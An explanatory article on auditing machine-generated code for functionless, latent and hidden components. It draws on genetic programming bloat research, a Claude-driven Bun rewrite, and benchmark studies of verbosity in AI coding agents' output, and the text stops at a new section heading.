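# Auditing machine-generated code for functionless and hidden components

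## What functionless and hidden code are

Functionless code is code that an engineer could remove from a program without changing the program's behaviour on any possible input. Latent code has no effect on any input the testers tried, so it looks the same in testing, but some other input, its trigger, would make it act. Hidden functionality is behaviour that neither the requirements nor the documentation mention, whether or not it is deliberate. Human programmers produce all three, but these matter more in machine-written programs, which can go into use before any person has read every line.

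### Two ways in which machines write programs

Genetic programming is a search method that breeds programs. *On Linear Genetic Programming* (Brameier, 2004) describes the cycle. The system starts with a population of random programs and scores each one. It picks programs that score better than their rivals and makes new ones from them, either by swapping stretches of code between two parents or by changing one small element at random. It then scores the new programs and repeats the process until a stopping condition is met, and the best program found is the result. The scores are based on fitness cases, which are example inputs with known correct outputs. For a program meant to compute a fee, one fitness case might be a weight of 3 and a fee of 6. John Koza, who named the method, bred programs in the form of trees. Brameier works with the linear variant, where a program is a list of simple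 instructions and each instruction stores its result in a memory variable, or register. Linear programs look much like ordinary code, so most of what Brameier found applies to ordinary code too.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model inside a loop, with tools for reading and writing files, running commands and running tests; OpenAI Codex and Claude Code are two examples. The model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code to produce more of both. On each pass through the loop, the model selects the next tool to run, and the loop ends when the model outputs "finish". The loop takes only 18 lines of code in the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a task into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and lists running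 the tests as a way to verify.

People accept code from both methods largely because it passes tests. In genetic programming there is often no other standard. The fitness cases usually cover a small fraction of the possible inputs, so, as Brameier notes, a program's fitness may reflect its behaviour only in part. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problem reports from open-source projects. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a submission succeeds when the patch (the proposed change to the code) can be applied and the associated tests pass. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls this a necessary first step but an incomplete basis for judging a patch, since the tests capture only the behaviour they cover.

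Outside benchmarks, engineers add other checks but still rely heavily on tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, with about 64 copies of the model Claude working at the busiest times. The change added just over a million lines in 11 days. Separate copies of Claude reviewed the new code, and Sumner read a lot of it by hand. The change was merged once the whole test suite passed on all platforms, including nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one of them. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. Two of them are discussed below.

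### A seven-line example

The following program computes a delivery fee from a whole-number weight, w, and a six-digit customer code. Suppose the client asked only for a fee of twice the weight.

```
1  a = 2 * w
2  b = a + 7
3  a = a + 1
4  a = a - 1
5  if w > 10 and w < 5: a = 99
6  if code == 730114: a = 0
7  return a
```

Lines 1 and 7 do the whole job.

No number is both above 10 and below 5, so the assignment in line 5 is unreachable code, meaning it never runs. *CWE-561*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, has a less obvious example. Two private functions call each other, but nothing else calls either one, so neither ever runs. The entry is titled "Dead Code", and since October 2026 it has included a note that people use the phrase to mean different things. Brameier, for example, uses it for instructions that run but whose results are never used.

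Line 2 is of that sort, because it computes b and nothing afterwards reads b. Brameier calls such an instruction a structural intron. The word *intron* comes from genetics, where it means a stretch of DNA that the cell does not translate into protein. In genetic programming it means an instruction or group of instructions that does not affect the output, and *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) still uses it in much that way. The intron in line 2 is structural because the program's layout shows, without running the code, that no path leads from b to the returned value.

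A line whose value is "never used" may still be needed, because it can do something besides compute a value. This caused one of the Bun regressions. A call that added a file to the development server's reload list sat inside an assertion, a check that programmers include to catch their own mistakes. In Zig, the contents of that assertion ran in every build. The Rust form that replaced it is removed from release builds along with everything inside it. The release build could do without the check, but it needed the call. Without it, the file was no longer added to the list, and automatic reloading broke for some projects.

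Line 3 adds 1 to a and line 4 subtracts it, so together they have no effect. Unlike b, a is used to calculate the fee, so a reader can't spot the pair from the layout and has to work out the values. Brameier calls this a semantic intron, and the thesis gives adding 1 and then subtracting 1 as an example. The two lines are functionless only as a pair. Removing only line 3 makes the fee 1 too low, and removing only line 4 makes it 1 too high. The cancellation also depends on w being a whole number. Brameier's registers hold floating-point numbers, which computers round, so adding 1 to a very tiny fraction and then subtracting 1 can leave 0.

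In Brameier's scheme, line 5 is also a semantic intron, since it would write to a if it ever ran. An impossible condition can also disguise other functionless code. If line 5 set a to b instead of to 99, b would appear to affect the fee through an assignment that never runs. Line 2 would still be functionless, but a reader could no longer tell this from the layout.

Only some duplicate code is functionless. The example has no duplicates, but if a second copy of line 1 came right after the first, an engineer could delete either copy, though not both. If line 3 appeared twice in a row and line 4 were missing, an engineer could delete neither copy, because each adds 1 to the fee, and could only replace the two with a single "a = a + 2". Brameier distinguishes introns from code like this, which has a shorter equivalent but can't simply be removed. A function that an agent has pasted into two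 files, each with its own callers, is the same kind of code. An engineer can merge the copies, but deleting one outright breaks its callers.

That leaves line 6, which waives the fee for one code out of a million. Tests that use other codes pass with or without line 6, so it is latent, and its trigger is 730114. It is also hidden functionality, because nobody asked for a code that makes delivery free. MITRE's *CWE-912* describes hidden functionality as undocumented, outside the specification, and not accessible through an interface obvious to users or administrators. The entry covers hidden games and hard-coded accounts that developers leave in to reduce support work, as well as malicious code.

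Code can be latent or hidden without being both. A wireless access point in MITRE's entry came with an undisclosed remote-login service that was on by default, so the service was hidden but not latent. A documented surcharge for weights above 1,000 would not be hidden, but it would be latent if no test used such a weight.

Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust included a real example of latent code. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that overflows into extra blocks of memory. Each block had room for 2,048 entries in the Zig version but only 64 in the Rust version, where a comment marked the number as a placeholder. This cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test still passed, but Sumner reports that Bun crashed when real projects hit the lower limit.

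### The gap between two definitions

Brameier gives two definitions of a noneffective instruction. The first requires that the instruction have no influence on the program's output for any possible input. The second, which Brameier calls weaker, requires this only for the fitness cases, which correspond to tests in ordinary software.

Let D be the set of inputs on which deleting a piece of code would change the program's output, and let T be the set of inputs that the tests use. The code is noneffective in the first sense, or functionless, if D is empty. It is noneffective in the second sense if D and T share no inputs. All functionless code also meets the second definition, because an empty D shares no inputs with any T. Latent code meets only the second definition, because its D contains inputs but none of them are in T.

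For line 6, D contains every input with the code 730114 and a nonzero weight. At weight 0 the fee is 0 anyway, so even a test that used the right code could miss the line. The table assumes that the test suite covers a good range of weights but that no test uses 730114.

| Line | Kind | No influence for any possible input? | No influence on the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working code | No | No |
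| 2 | Result never used (structural intron) | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 4 together | Cancels itself out (semantic intron) | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Unreachable (semantic intron) | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Latent code and hidden functionality | No | Yes |
| 7 | Working code | No | No |

Someone who has only the test results sees only the last column, where lines 5 and 6 look the same. Adding a test with weight 3 and code 730114 would put a member of D into T, and line 6 would stop being latent without any change to the program. Whether code is functionless therefore depends only on the program, while whether it is latent also depends on which tests are run.

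Brameier also warns about acting on the weaker definition, since removing code that is noneffective only on the fitness cases may change how the program behaves on new data. That change would be welcome for line 6, but not if the line were a safety check for a rare overload. Brameier counts code as a semantic intron even if it is noneffective only in the second sense, so line 6 is a semantic intron whenever the fitness cases miss its trigger. An auditor who borrows the term would do better to reserve it for the first sense.

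Applying the first definition to everyday software requires deciding what counts as output. Brameier's programs only return values. If nothing else counted as output, an audit would miss the example in MITRE's entry on hidden functionality, a card-payment function that also emails each card number to a dishonest developer. The function sends the email on every payment, and doing so need not change the returned value. An audit therefore has to count messages sent, files written and anything else the program does as output.

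The definition also depends on what counts as a "possible input". If another part of the delivery system rejected every code that starts with 7, line 6 would be functionless within that system. It would become live again if someone reused the fee calculator in a system that accepts those codes.

### Why an auditor cares

Most obviously, functionless code takes time to read. An auditor reading line 2 has to search the rest of the program for a use of b before dismissing the line, which is trivial in a seven-line program but very time-consuming in one with a million lines. Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, report that bloat, the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in performance, likewise makes programs slower to evaluate and harder to understand.

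Functionless code can also be a symptom of a security flaw. MITRE's *CWE-1164*, an entry on code that can be removed without affecting functionality, cites the "goto fail" bug in Apple's software for secure connections. A misplaced jump instruction made later code unreachable, so the software skipped its validation of certificates, the credentials by which a website proves its identity. An attacker could then intercept traffic between the two ends of a connection. Deleting the unreachable code would not have fixed the flaw. The code's indentation did not match the order in which it ran, which may have made the fault harder for human auditors to see.

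MITRE notes that hidden functionality gives attackers more places to try, even when nobody meant any harm by it. Unreachable code also carries some risk. Saying that no possible input can reach it assumes that the program runs as written. An attacker who has already exploited another flaw, such as one that lets them overwrite parts of the program's memory, can sometimes make the program run this code.

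Passing tests can also give false assurance that a program is correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies that measured this on SWE-bench. One manually analyzed 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent and found that 12.75% were wrong but still passed the tests. The other looked only at passing patches, from three systems, and found that 7.8% were incorrect on average. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the first figure is a poor guide to how often current agents go wrong. Not every wrong patch contains latent code, since the fault may lie in code that the agent failed to write.

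## Why evolved programs fill with code that does nothing

Most instructions in an evolved program usually do nothing. Brameier bred programs for six medical classification problems and found that structural introns made up about 80% of the average program, ranging from 66% on one problem to 91% on another. The share of functionless code was probably higher, because this count leaves out semantic introns.

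The share also rises when programs are allowed to grow longer. In another of Brameier's experiments, programs had to reproduce a hat-shaped surface from 400 sample points, and only the maximum program length varied. The table gives averages over all the programs bred in 100 runs of 1,000 generations. "Connected" instructions are those whose results can reach the output, so they include any semantic introns.

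| Maximum length | Average length | Connected instructions | Structural introns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15 | 38% |
| 50 | 48 | 26 | 46% |
| 100 | 94 | 40 | 57% |
| 200 | 180 | 60 | 67% |
| 500 | 410 | 97 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 751 | 145 | 81% |

Raising the program length limit from 50 to 1,000 instructions gave programs less than six times as much connected code but more than 27 times as many structural introns. It also more than quadrupled the error of the best programs. But on another task, which involved telling apart points on two spirals, the error fell as the limit rose, so not all growth is bloat. Poli, Langdon and colleagues (2007) likewise note in *Genetic Programming* that programs often start small and have to grow before they can handle all the fitness cases.

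*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) shows how far bloat can go. The programs had to solve a small circuit-design task in which two input bits select which of four other bits to output. Langdon bred 500 tree-shaped programs at a time, using crossover (swapping code between parents) and no mutation. By generation 312 of one run, every tree had a perfect score. The trees still kept growing, and in generation 5,355 one reached the cap of a million nodes (each a single function or input). Only about 500 nodes per tree affected the output. Other runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and produced trees of more than 100 million nodes.

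Langdon's task takes six bits of input, so it has only 64 possible inputs. The fitness cases covered all of them, which tests of everyday software cannot do. Code that didn't change the test results therefore couldn't change the output for any input, so none of the surplus code was latent.

### The size equation

A short formula shows what any explanation of bloat has to account for. Suppose a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, so a program with fitness 3 is three times as likely to be picked as one with fitness 1. Suppose also that crossover is symmetric, meaning that offspring are on average as long as their parents. The expected average length of the next generation then equals the expected length of a selected parent.

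With N programs, program i has a chance of fitness_i / (N × mean fitness) of filling any given parent's place. Multiplying each length by that chance and adding up gives the mean of length × fitness, divided by mean fitness. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so:

```
expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness
```

The covariance measures whether longer programs tend to have higher fitness. It is the average, over all programs, of each program's difference from the mean length multiplied by its difference from the mean fitness.

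Suppose four programs have lengths 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean length is 25 and the mean fitness is 2. The products of the deviations from these means are 15, 0, 0 and 15, so the covariance is 30 / 4 = 7.5. Dividing by the mean fitness gives an expected growth of 7.5 / 2 = 3.75 instructions in one generation. We can check this directly from the programs' chances of becoming a parent, which are 1/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 3/8. The expected length of a parent is therefore 28.75, which is 3.75 more than the mean length.

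The formula is a special case of Price's theorem, a general result from evolutionary biology about selection. For other selection methods, such as the small tournaments that Brameier and Langdon used, the formula uses each program's chance of selection instead of its fitness. Either way, symmetric crossover alone can't lengthen programs on average. The theories of bloat differ over why selection would favour long programs.

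The formula also suggests a remedy, parsimony pressure, which penalizes programs for their length. If the system subtracts c × length from each program's fitness, the covariance between length and fitness falls by c times the variance of length. Setting c = Cov(length, fitness) / Var(length) brings the covariance to zero. The variance of length in the example is 125, so c = 7.5 / 125 = 0.06.

| Length | Fitness | Fitness after the charge | Chance of becoming a parent |
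|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 30% |

The expected length of a parent is now 2 + 8 + 3 + 12 = 25, so expected growth is zero. But the program with the best score now ranks below a program half its length. The penalty blocks useful growth along with bloat, and the system has to recalculate c in every generation because lengths and scores change. Brameier notes that a fixed penalty has the most effect late in a run, when programs are long.

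Brameier preferred to select programs by score first and then, some of the time, to breed only from the shortest of those selected. On the hat-shaped surface, applying the second step half the time cut the average length from 180 instructions to 78 and the error from 15.4 to 9.6. Applying it every time cut the length to 8 but doubled the error.

On the spiral problem, a version aimed only at structural introns almost eliminated them, yet the average program stayed about as long as before because connected code grew from 102 instructions to 181. Brameier concludes that semantic introns had replaced the structural ones. This is worse for an auditor, since semantic introns are much harder to find. It also suggests that something in the search favours padding of whatever kind is available.

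### Hitchhiking and protection

The simplest theory is hitchhiking. Selection copies whole programs, so when a useful instruction gives a program a high score, any introns it contains get copied too. Crossover can then carry useful code and introns together into other programs.

Copying code between programs seems to make them longer. Brameier compared crossover with a mutation that replaces a stretch of code with random instructions. With a limit of 200 instructions, programs averaged 180 instructions under crossover and 72 under mutation on the hat-shaped surface, and 185 and 121 on the spirals. Random code can't pass introns from one program to another, but it also does more damage than code from a working program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hitchhiking.

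A larger gap in the theory is that it explains how introns spread but not why their number should rise. A shorter program with the same useful code gets the same score and is copied just as often, so hitchhiking alone produces no covariance between length and fitness.

Functionless code gives a program an advantage by protecting its useful code from harmful changes. Langdon traces the idea to Andrew Singleton, and Poli and colleagues call it replication accuracy theory. Most crossovers do harm. In Brameier's experiments, 70 to 90% of them left the offspring with a worse score than the parent. If two programs share the same ten useful instructions, but one is 20 instructions long and the other 100, a change to one randomly chosen instruction hits useful code half the time in the short program and a tenth of the time in the long one. The two programs have the same score, but more of the long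 program's offspring will keep that score, and they inherit its padding.

Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, tested this directly, without crossover. Simulated agents competed for food on a grid, each controlled by a program of at most 27 instructions. In one set-up, an agent could carry out two instructions per turn and always died before its second turn, so nothing after the second instruction ran. A two-instruction program, "reproduce, then move", dominated at first. After about 20,000 generations, longer programs that ran the same two instructions displaced it.

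In that run, a newborn agent's program could receive at most one mutation, at a random place, so a long unused tail made the mutation less likely to hit the two instructions that mattered. Stevenson then gave every instruction its own chance of mutating. Those two instructions were now equally exposed in programs of any length, and the long programs lost their advantage. This is good evidence that protection from mutation can cause bloat by itself, although Stevenson shows only one representative run of each kind. Bloated programs lost in set-ups where agents had to spend their limited turns carrying out the surplus instructions.

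Langdon's trees had the same kind of protection against crossover. The useful nodes were near the root, surrounded by nodes that gave the same output for all 64 inputs. Each of these constant nodes had a large subtree beneath it that no longer affected the tree's output. In the 500 generations after the population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of offspring differed from their parent only beneath a constant node, and fewer than 1 in 200 of these scored worse than their parent. About 40% of the few offspring that differed elsewhere scored worse.

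The theory that padding builds up as a defence predicts that harmful crossovers will become rarer during a run, but Brameier found that their rate mostly rose before levelling off. The share of introns increased only in the early generations, until programs reached the maximum length and connected code began to displace them. Even with a higher limit, the share of connected code did not fall over a whole run. Brameier still accepts that introns give some protection by reducing how much useful code each crossover replaces, even if the crossover does harm anyway.

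### Two biases in crossover

According to the removal bias theory, inactive code tends to sit low in a program's tree, in smaller-than-average subtrees. A crossover that removes only inactive code leaves the score unchanged, so its offspring are likely to survive. The removed subtree is small, but its replacement comes from anywhere in another tree and is on average bigger. As Poli and colleagues explain, offspring that keep their parents' score therefore tend to be longer than their parents.

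Langdon's data show this bias. In a typical run, 6,695 offspring scored worse than their two parents, which both had perfect scores. Of these offspring, 3,428 were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 2,018 were larger. The size of that parent mattered far more, since 90% of those parents were smaller than the population's average. Small trees have less padding, so a random cut is more likely to hit something useful, as protection predicts. Protection also explains why trees kept growing after they all had perfect scores, because crossover still produced a few damaged offspring, mostly small ones, and selection removed them.

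Removal bias may not extend beyond trees. Brameier took an experiment that had supported it in trees and repeated it on linear programs. Removing code did more harm than inserting it only when the piece was longer than about 70% of the program, and such large pieces were rare.

Crossover bias can make programs grow even without introns. Suppose two parents each have 20 instructions, and crossover swaps 15 instructions from one for 5 from the other. The offspring have 10 and 30 instructions, so the average is still 20. If the task needs at least 12 instructions, only the longer one can score well and reproduce, and the average rises to 30. Poli and colleagues report that repeated crossover pushes a population towards having very many tiny programs and a few long ones. Since the tiny ones can't solve any interesting problem, selection favours programs of above-average length.

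In line with this, Brameier found much less growth when exchanged pieces could differ in length by only one instruction. The average length fell from 180 to 48 on the hat-shaped surface and from 185 to 56 on the spirals. But the restriction slows growth from any cause, so the result fits other theories too. In Langdon's runs, the theory predicted the most common tree size and the extremes reasonably well, but sizes often clustered more tightly than predicted.

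Crossover bias is most convincing as an explanation early in a run, when many programs are too small to contain a solution. Late in Langdon's runs, trees had hundreds of thousands of nodes, and a solution needed about 500. Even smaller-than-average trees had ample room for one, so lack of room can't explain why they produced most of the damaged offspring.

### More long programs than short ones

Another theory is based on how many programs of each length can do the same task. Suppose a task needs one useful instruction, and any of ten harmless instructions can go before or after it. One program of length one does the job, as do 20 of length two, 300 of length three and 4,000 of length four. A search that moves randomly among programs with equal scores will spend most of its time among the long ones because there are more of them.

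Poli and colleagues report proofs that, past a certain length, the fraction of programs that compute any given function is practically constant. The proofs cover tree programs without side effects and machine code without loops. Since the total number of programs grows exponentially with length, the number that compute a given function does too.

Brameier tested how programs drift by allowing only mutations that inserted or deleted one instruction or changed part of one. In some runs, the system discarded every offspring whose mutation was neutral, meaning it scored exactly the same as its parent. In others, it discarded every offspring that scored worse.

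| Problem | Average length, all offspring kept | Worse offspring rejected | Neutral offspring rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat-shaped surface | 140 | 139 | 38 |
| Distance calculation | 78 | 78 | 24 |
| Spirals | 128 | 117 | 37 |
| Three chains | 132 | 124 | 34 |

With steps this small, most growth came through neutral changes. Brameier leaves open whether programs drifted towards greater length or selection favoured those with more padding. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because padding also makes changes more likely to be neutral. Rejecting worse offspring doesn't settle the question either, since ordinary selection would soon have removed most of them anyway.

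The greater number of possible long programs does not seem enough to explain why evolved programs grow. When Langdon switched selection off, tree sizes rose and fell like a random walk, even though far more long programs than short ones were still possible. Once such a population contained only tiny trees, crossover could not make them large again. Brameier adds that a search never samples all programs evenly. Mutations that always acted on connected code kept programs small, even though the space of possible programs was the same.

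If selection sustains bloat, bloat should weaken once trees grow large enough. In a tree of 250,000 nodes with 500 useful ones, a random crossover hits useful code about once in 500 tries, or once per generation in a population of 500. At 100 million nodes, that happens about once in 400 generations. With hardly any damaged offspring to remove, selection has almost no effect, and tree size should drift up and down. Langdon proposes a loose and somewhat ragged limit to bloat, and the runs of 100,000 generations give it some support.

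### Does the surplus help the search?

Code that adds nothing to the finished program may still have helped the search find it. Sotto, Rothlauf and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Influence of Non-effective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming*, tested four ways in which structural introns might help:

- as memory, by storing useful code that a later change can reconnect
- by keeping the population diverse
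- by allowing more neutral mutations, so that programs can change without losing fitness
- as raw material for programs to grow

The tests covered formula-fitting, classification and digital circuits. Introns contained evolved information that mutations could reactivate, and they could increase the diversity of the working code, but neither effect improved the search. Letting mutations act on introns as well as on connected code improved it significantly. This change raised the rate of neutral mutations and gave programs more material to grow from, and these two effects together produced the improvement.

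In two of Brameier's example runs on the spirals problem, unconnected code built up while the best score stayed the same. When the score improved, the unconnected code shrank and the connected code jumped in size. Brameier interprets this as old code coming back into use. Sotto and colleagues agree that unconnected code can act as a memory in this way, but in their tests this memory did not improve the search.

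The two sets of results conflict on neutral mutations. When Brameier rejected all neutral changes, the error rose from 13.6 to 20.0 on the spirals and from 15.5 to 24.6 on the three chains, but fell on the two formula-fitting problems. Rejecting only the changes that left connected code untouched did no harm on any of the four problems. In Brameier's experiments, then, any benefit came from neutral changes to connected code, while Sotto and colleagues found a benefit from mutating introns too. The systems and problems differed, and neither result shows that introns help in general.

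Protecting working code from disruption can help the search as well as cause bloat. Brameier filled the starting programs up to the 200-instruction limit with blank instructions. Under crossover, the error on the hat-shaped surface fell from 15.4 to 5.6, and connected code shrank from 67 instructions to 30. Blank instructions hold no information and can never come back into use, so the most likely benefit is that each crossover disturbed less working code. With mutations that changed one connected instruction at a time, good solutions did not depend on structural introns. The value of padding seems to depend on how much working code each change disrupts.

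Stevenson suggested that long stretches of unused code might also supply material for complex new behaviour, but did not test this. All these benefits, if real, apply only during the search, so functionless code serves no purpose in the finished program.

### Generators without crossover

Selecting programs on test results alone doesn't always produce bloat. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, built a system that writes each generation of programs from scratch, using stored probabilities to choose which rules to apply. It then raises the probabilities of the rules used in the best programs and lowers the probabilities of those used in the worst. The task was to rediscover a law of how materials deform. Over 20 runs, the average program size stayed almost constant, while under ordinary genetic programming it dropped at first and then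 rose exponentially.

The better of two versions found the law in 5 of 20 runs, so the search could succeed without bloat. But constant size did not guarantee that programs were free of redundant code, since Ratle and Sebag counted a program as correct if it matched the law after algebraic simplification. The system also limited program depth, which itself restrained growth.

Mutation alone produced bloat in Stevenson's simulation and in Brameier's runs, so removing crossover does not explain why Ratle and Sebag's results differed. In Stevenson's and Brameier's work, each program was an edited copy of an earlier one, so surplus code could pass from parent to offspring and build up, whereas Ratle and Sebag's system passed on only its probabilities.

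Coding agents can work either way. An agent that writes a program from an empty file starts afresh, while one that edits an existing project inherits whatever is already there. For generators that edit, the size equation needs a second term, because a rewritten program need not have the same average length as the original:

```
expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness
                               + average change in length when a selected program is rewritten
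```

If every candidate passes every test and nothing else counts toward fitness, all candidates are equally fit and the first term is zero. Growth then depends entirely on whether the generator tends to add more code than it removes. The tests don't limit this growth, because deleting an unneeded line doesn't improve a candidate's score.

Tests can't distinguish functionless code from latent code, so a generator that keeps whatever passes can pick up latent code along with harmless padding. It can also lose latent code that somebody needs, such as a safety check that no test triggers.

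Much of the rest does not apply to language models. Removal bias and crossover bias both depend on swapping randomly chosen pieces between programs, which language models do not do when writing code. Protection depends on changes being made at random, but an agent usually reads the code and chooses where to edit, so padding has no obvious protective value. The argument from numbers applies only if a generator chooses without preference among all programs that pass, and a language model is much more likely to produce code that resembles its training data.

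Of the explanations for functionless code in evolved programs, hitchhiking has the closest counterpart in code written by agents. An agent that reuses a working function can copy its unneeded lines along with the useful ones, and those lines stay if the copy passes its tests.

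## How much unnecessary code AI coding agents leave

Code written by AI agents contains a lot of duplication and padding, but the main studies do not measure how much of the code is functionless. They count patterns that a tool can detect without running the program, such as repeated lines, wordy constructions and very long functions. In the most detailed study, 44% of the lines in agents' programs were repetitive or wordy, compared with 19% in open-source projects.

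### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to keep building on code they wrote earlier. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. An agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint it gets a new specification and the code it left behind, but no record of the earlier conversation.

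One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that built Python into every part of its first version has to rewrite that version or work around it. The specifications describe only what the program accepts and produces, so the agent chooses the internal design. Agents never see the tests. Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models write Python, using a basic prompt that asked them only to satisfy the specification and keep track of the packages they used.

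The study's measure of unnecessary code is called verbosity:

```
verbosity = lines that are flagged, cloned or both / all lines of code
```

Flagged lines match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, which the researchers drew from agents' output, programming guidelines and complaints on social media. Cloned lines repeat the structure of other lines in the program. If a 100-line program has 20 flagged lines and 30 cloned lines, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 40%.

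A second measure, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few functions:

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines in the function)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. The program also has four functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines, each with a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The total mass is 240, so the program's erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%. An eroded program may have no surplus code, but any surplus is harder to find because a reader has to follow more paths before deciding whether a line is needed.

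Verbosity rose during 75.5% of runs, and erosion rose in 77%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%.

On a problem called forge, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The last version read seven options by hand, with two branches for each, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The agent never wrote a shared helper function.

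### The comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The projects' latest versions averaged 19% for verbosity and 34% for erosion, compared with 44% and 68% for the agents' programs. Only 18 of the projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

The researchers also sampled up to 30 commits, or saved changes, from each human project's history. The verbosity of agents' code rose by 1.44 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.22 points between consecutive sampled commits. This 6.6-fold difference is hard to interpret because a checkpoint always adds a feature, while the gap between two sampled commits may contain one small fix or a year's work. The share of histories that got worse depends less on the size of each step. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of agents'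 runs and 68% of the human projects with enough history to compare, a much smaller difference. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and 53% of those projects.

The basic prompt also puts agents at a disadvantage because it has no instruction to write readable code. The study tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, trivial wrappers and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt calls for a plan, then a simple solution, then refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

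| Model | Prompt | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 46% | 64% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 31% | 42% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 40% | 55% | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 33% | 51% | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 24% | 28% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 30% | 39% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 32% | 49% | 14.8% |
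| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 25% | 29% | 8.2% |
| Human projects | | 19% | 34% | |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 wrote code that was nearly as concise as the human projects and less eroded, so prompting can narrow the twofold gap. But GPT 5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints, and the two prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average. Part of the fall in verbosity may come from overlap between the prompt and the measure, since the prompt's list includes single-use variables, which also appear in the study's example of verbose code.

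Neither prompt did much to slow the decline in code quality. Code kept getting worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, except when GPT 5.4 had the anti-slop prompt. One reason may be that, from the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt told agents to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages redesign. But the plan-first prompt called for refactoring at every checkpoint, and the code still got worse.

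*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found even less benefit from such instructions. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code and re-tested ten techniques on four models, mostly on short, self-contained tasks. When models had one attempt per task, asking for good code increased the number of maintainability warnings from analysis tools on all four models and barely changed complexity. The benefit may have been smaller because a short function has less to tidy up than a program that has grown over eight checkpoints.

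Kadam tested a simpler method, in which the model wrote several programs for each task and a ranking based largely on analysis tools picked one. With the same number of attempts, this method matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-criticism and a reviewing agent on most measures that the ranking did not use. Sending the tools' warnings back to the model for repair cut maintainability warnings per thousand lines by more than 60%, but a second model acting as judge rated the repaired code lower than the code the ranking had picked.

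### Verbose code can still do work

An engineer could not simply delete 44% of an agent's program. In the forge example, removing any of the 14 branches would stop the program from accepting one way of typing one option. Similarly, among the human projects, the *transformers* library, a widely used collection of AI models, has a verbosity of 45.1% because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Deleting one would remove support for that family.

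Wordy code needs the same care. *SlopCodeBench* gives part of an agent's search tool as an example of verbosity. For each source file, the code does roughly this:

```
1  rules = the rules that apply to this file's language
2  if there are no such rules: go to the next file
3  read the file, using the chosen text encoding
4  matches = everything that the rules find in the file
5  if there are no matches: go to the next file
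6  add the matches to the results
```

The check on line 5 is functionless if the search always returns a list, because adding an empty list to the results changes nothing. The check on line 2 looks redundant too, but without it the program would also read files that no rule applies to. If one of those files used a different encoding, reading it could cause an error that nothing in this fragment handles. If no test includes such a file, line 2 is latent code that protects the program from a crash.

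The measure can also miss code that an auditor wants to find. In the delivery-fee program, the line that waives the fee for one customer code is short and does not repeat any other line, so the measure would count it only if it matched one of the 137 patterns. Verbosity can therefore overstate or understate the amount of functionless code. Orlanski and colleagues did not delete the flagged and cloned lines to see what changed.

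Verbose code also doesn't seem much more likely to fail at the next change. A program's pass rate at the next checkpoint had a correlation of −0.04 with its share of cloned lines and −0.05 with flagged patterns. Total program length was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21 with the next pass rate and 0.50 with the cost of the next checkpoint.

### Other counts of redundancy

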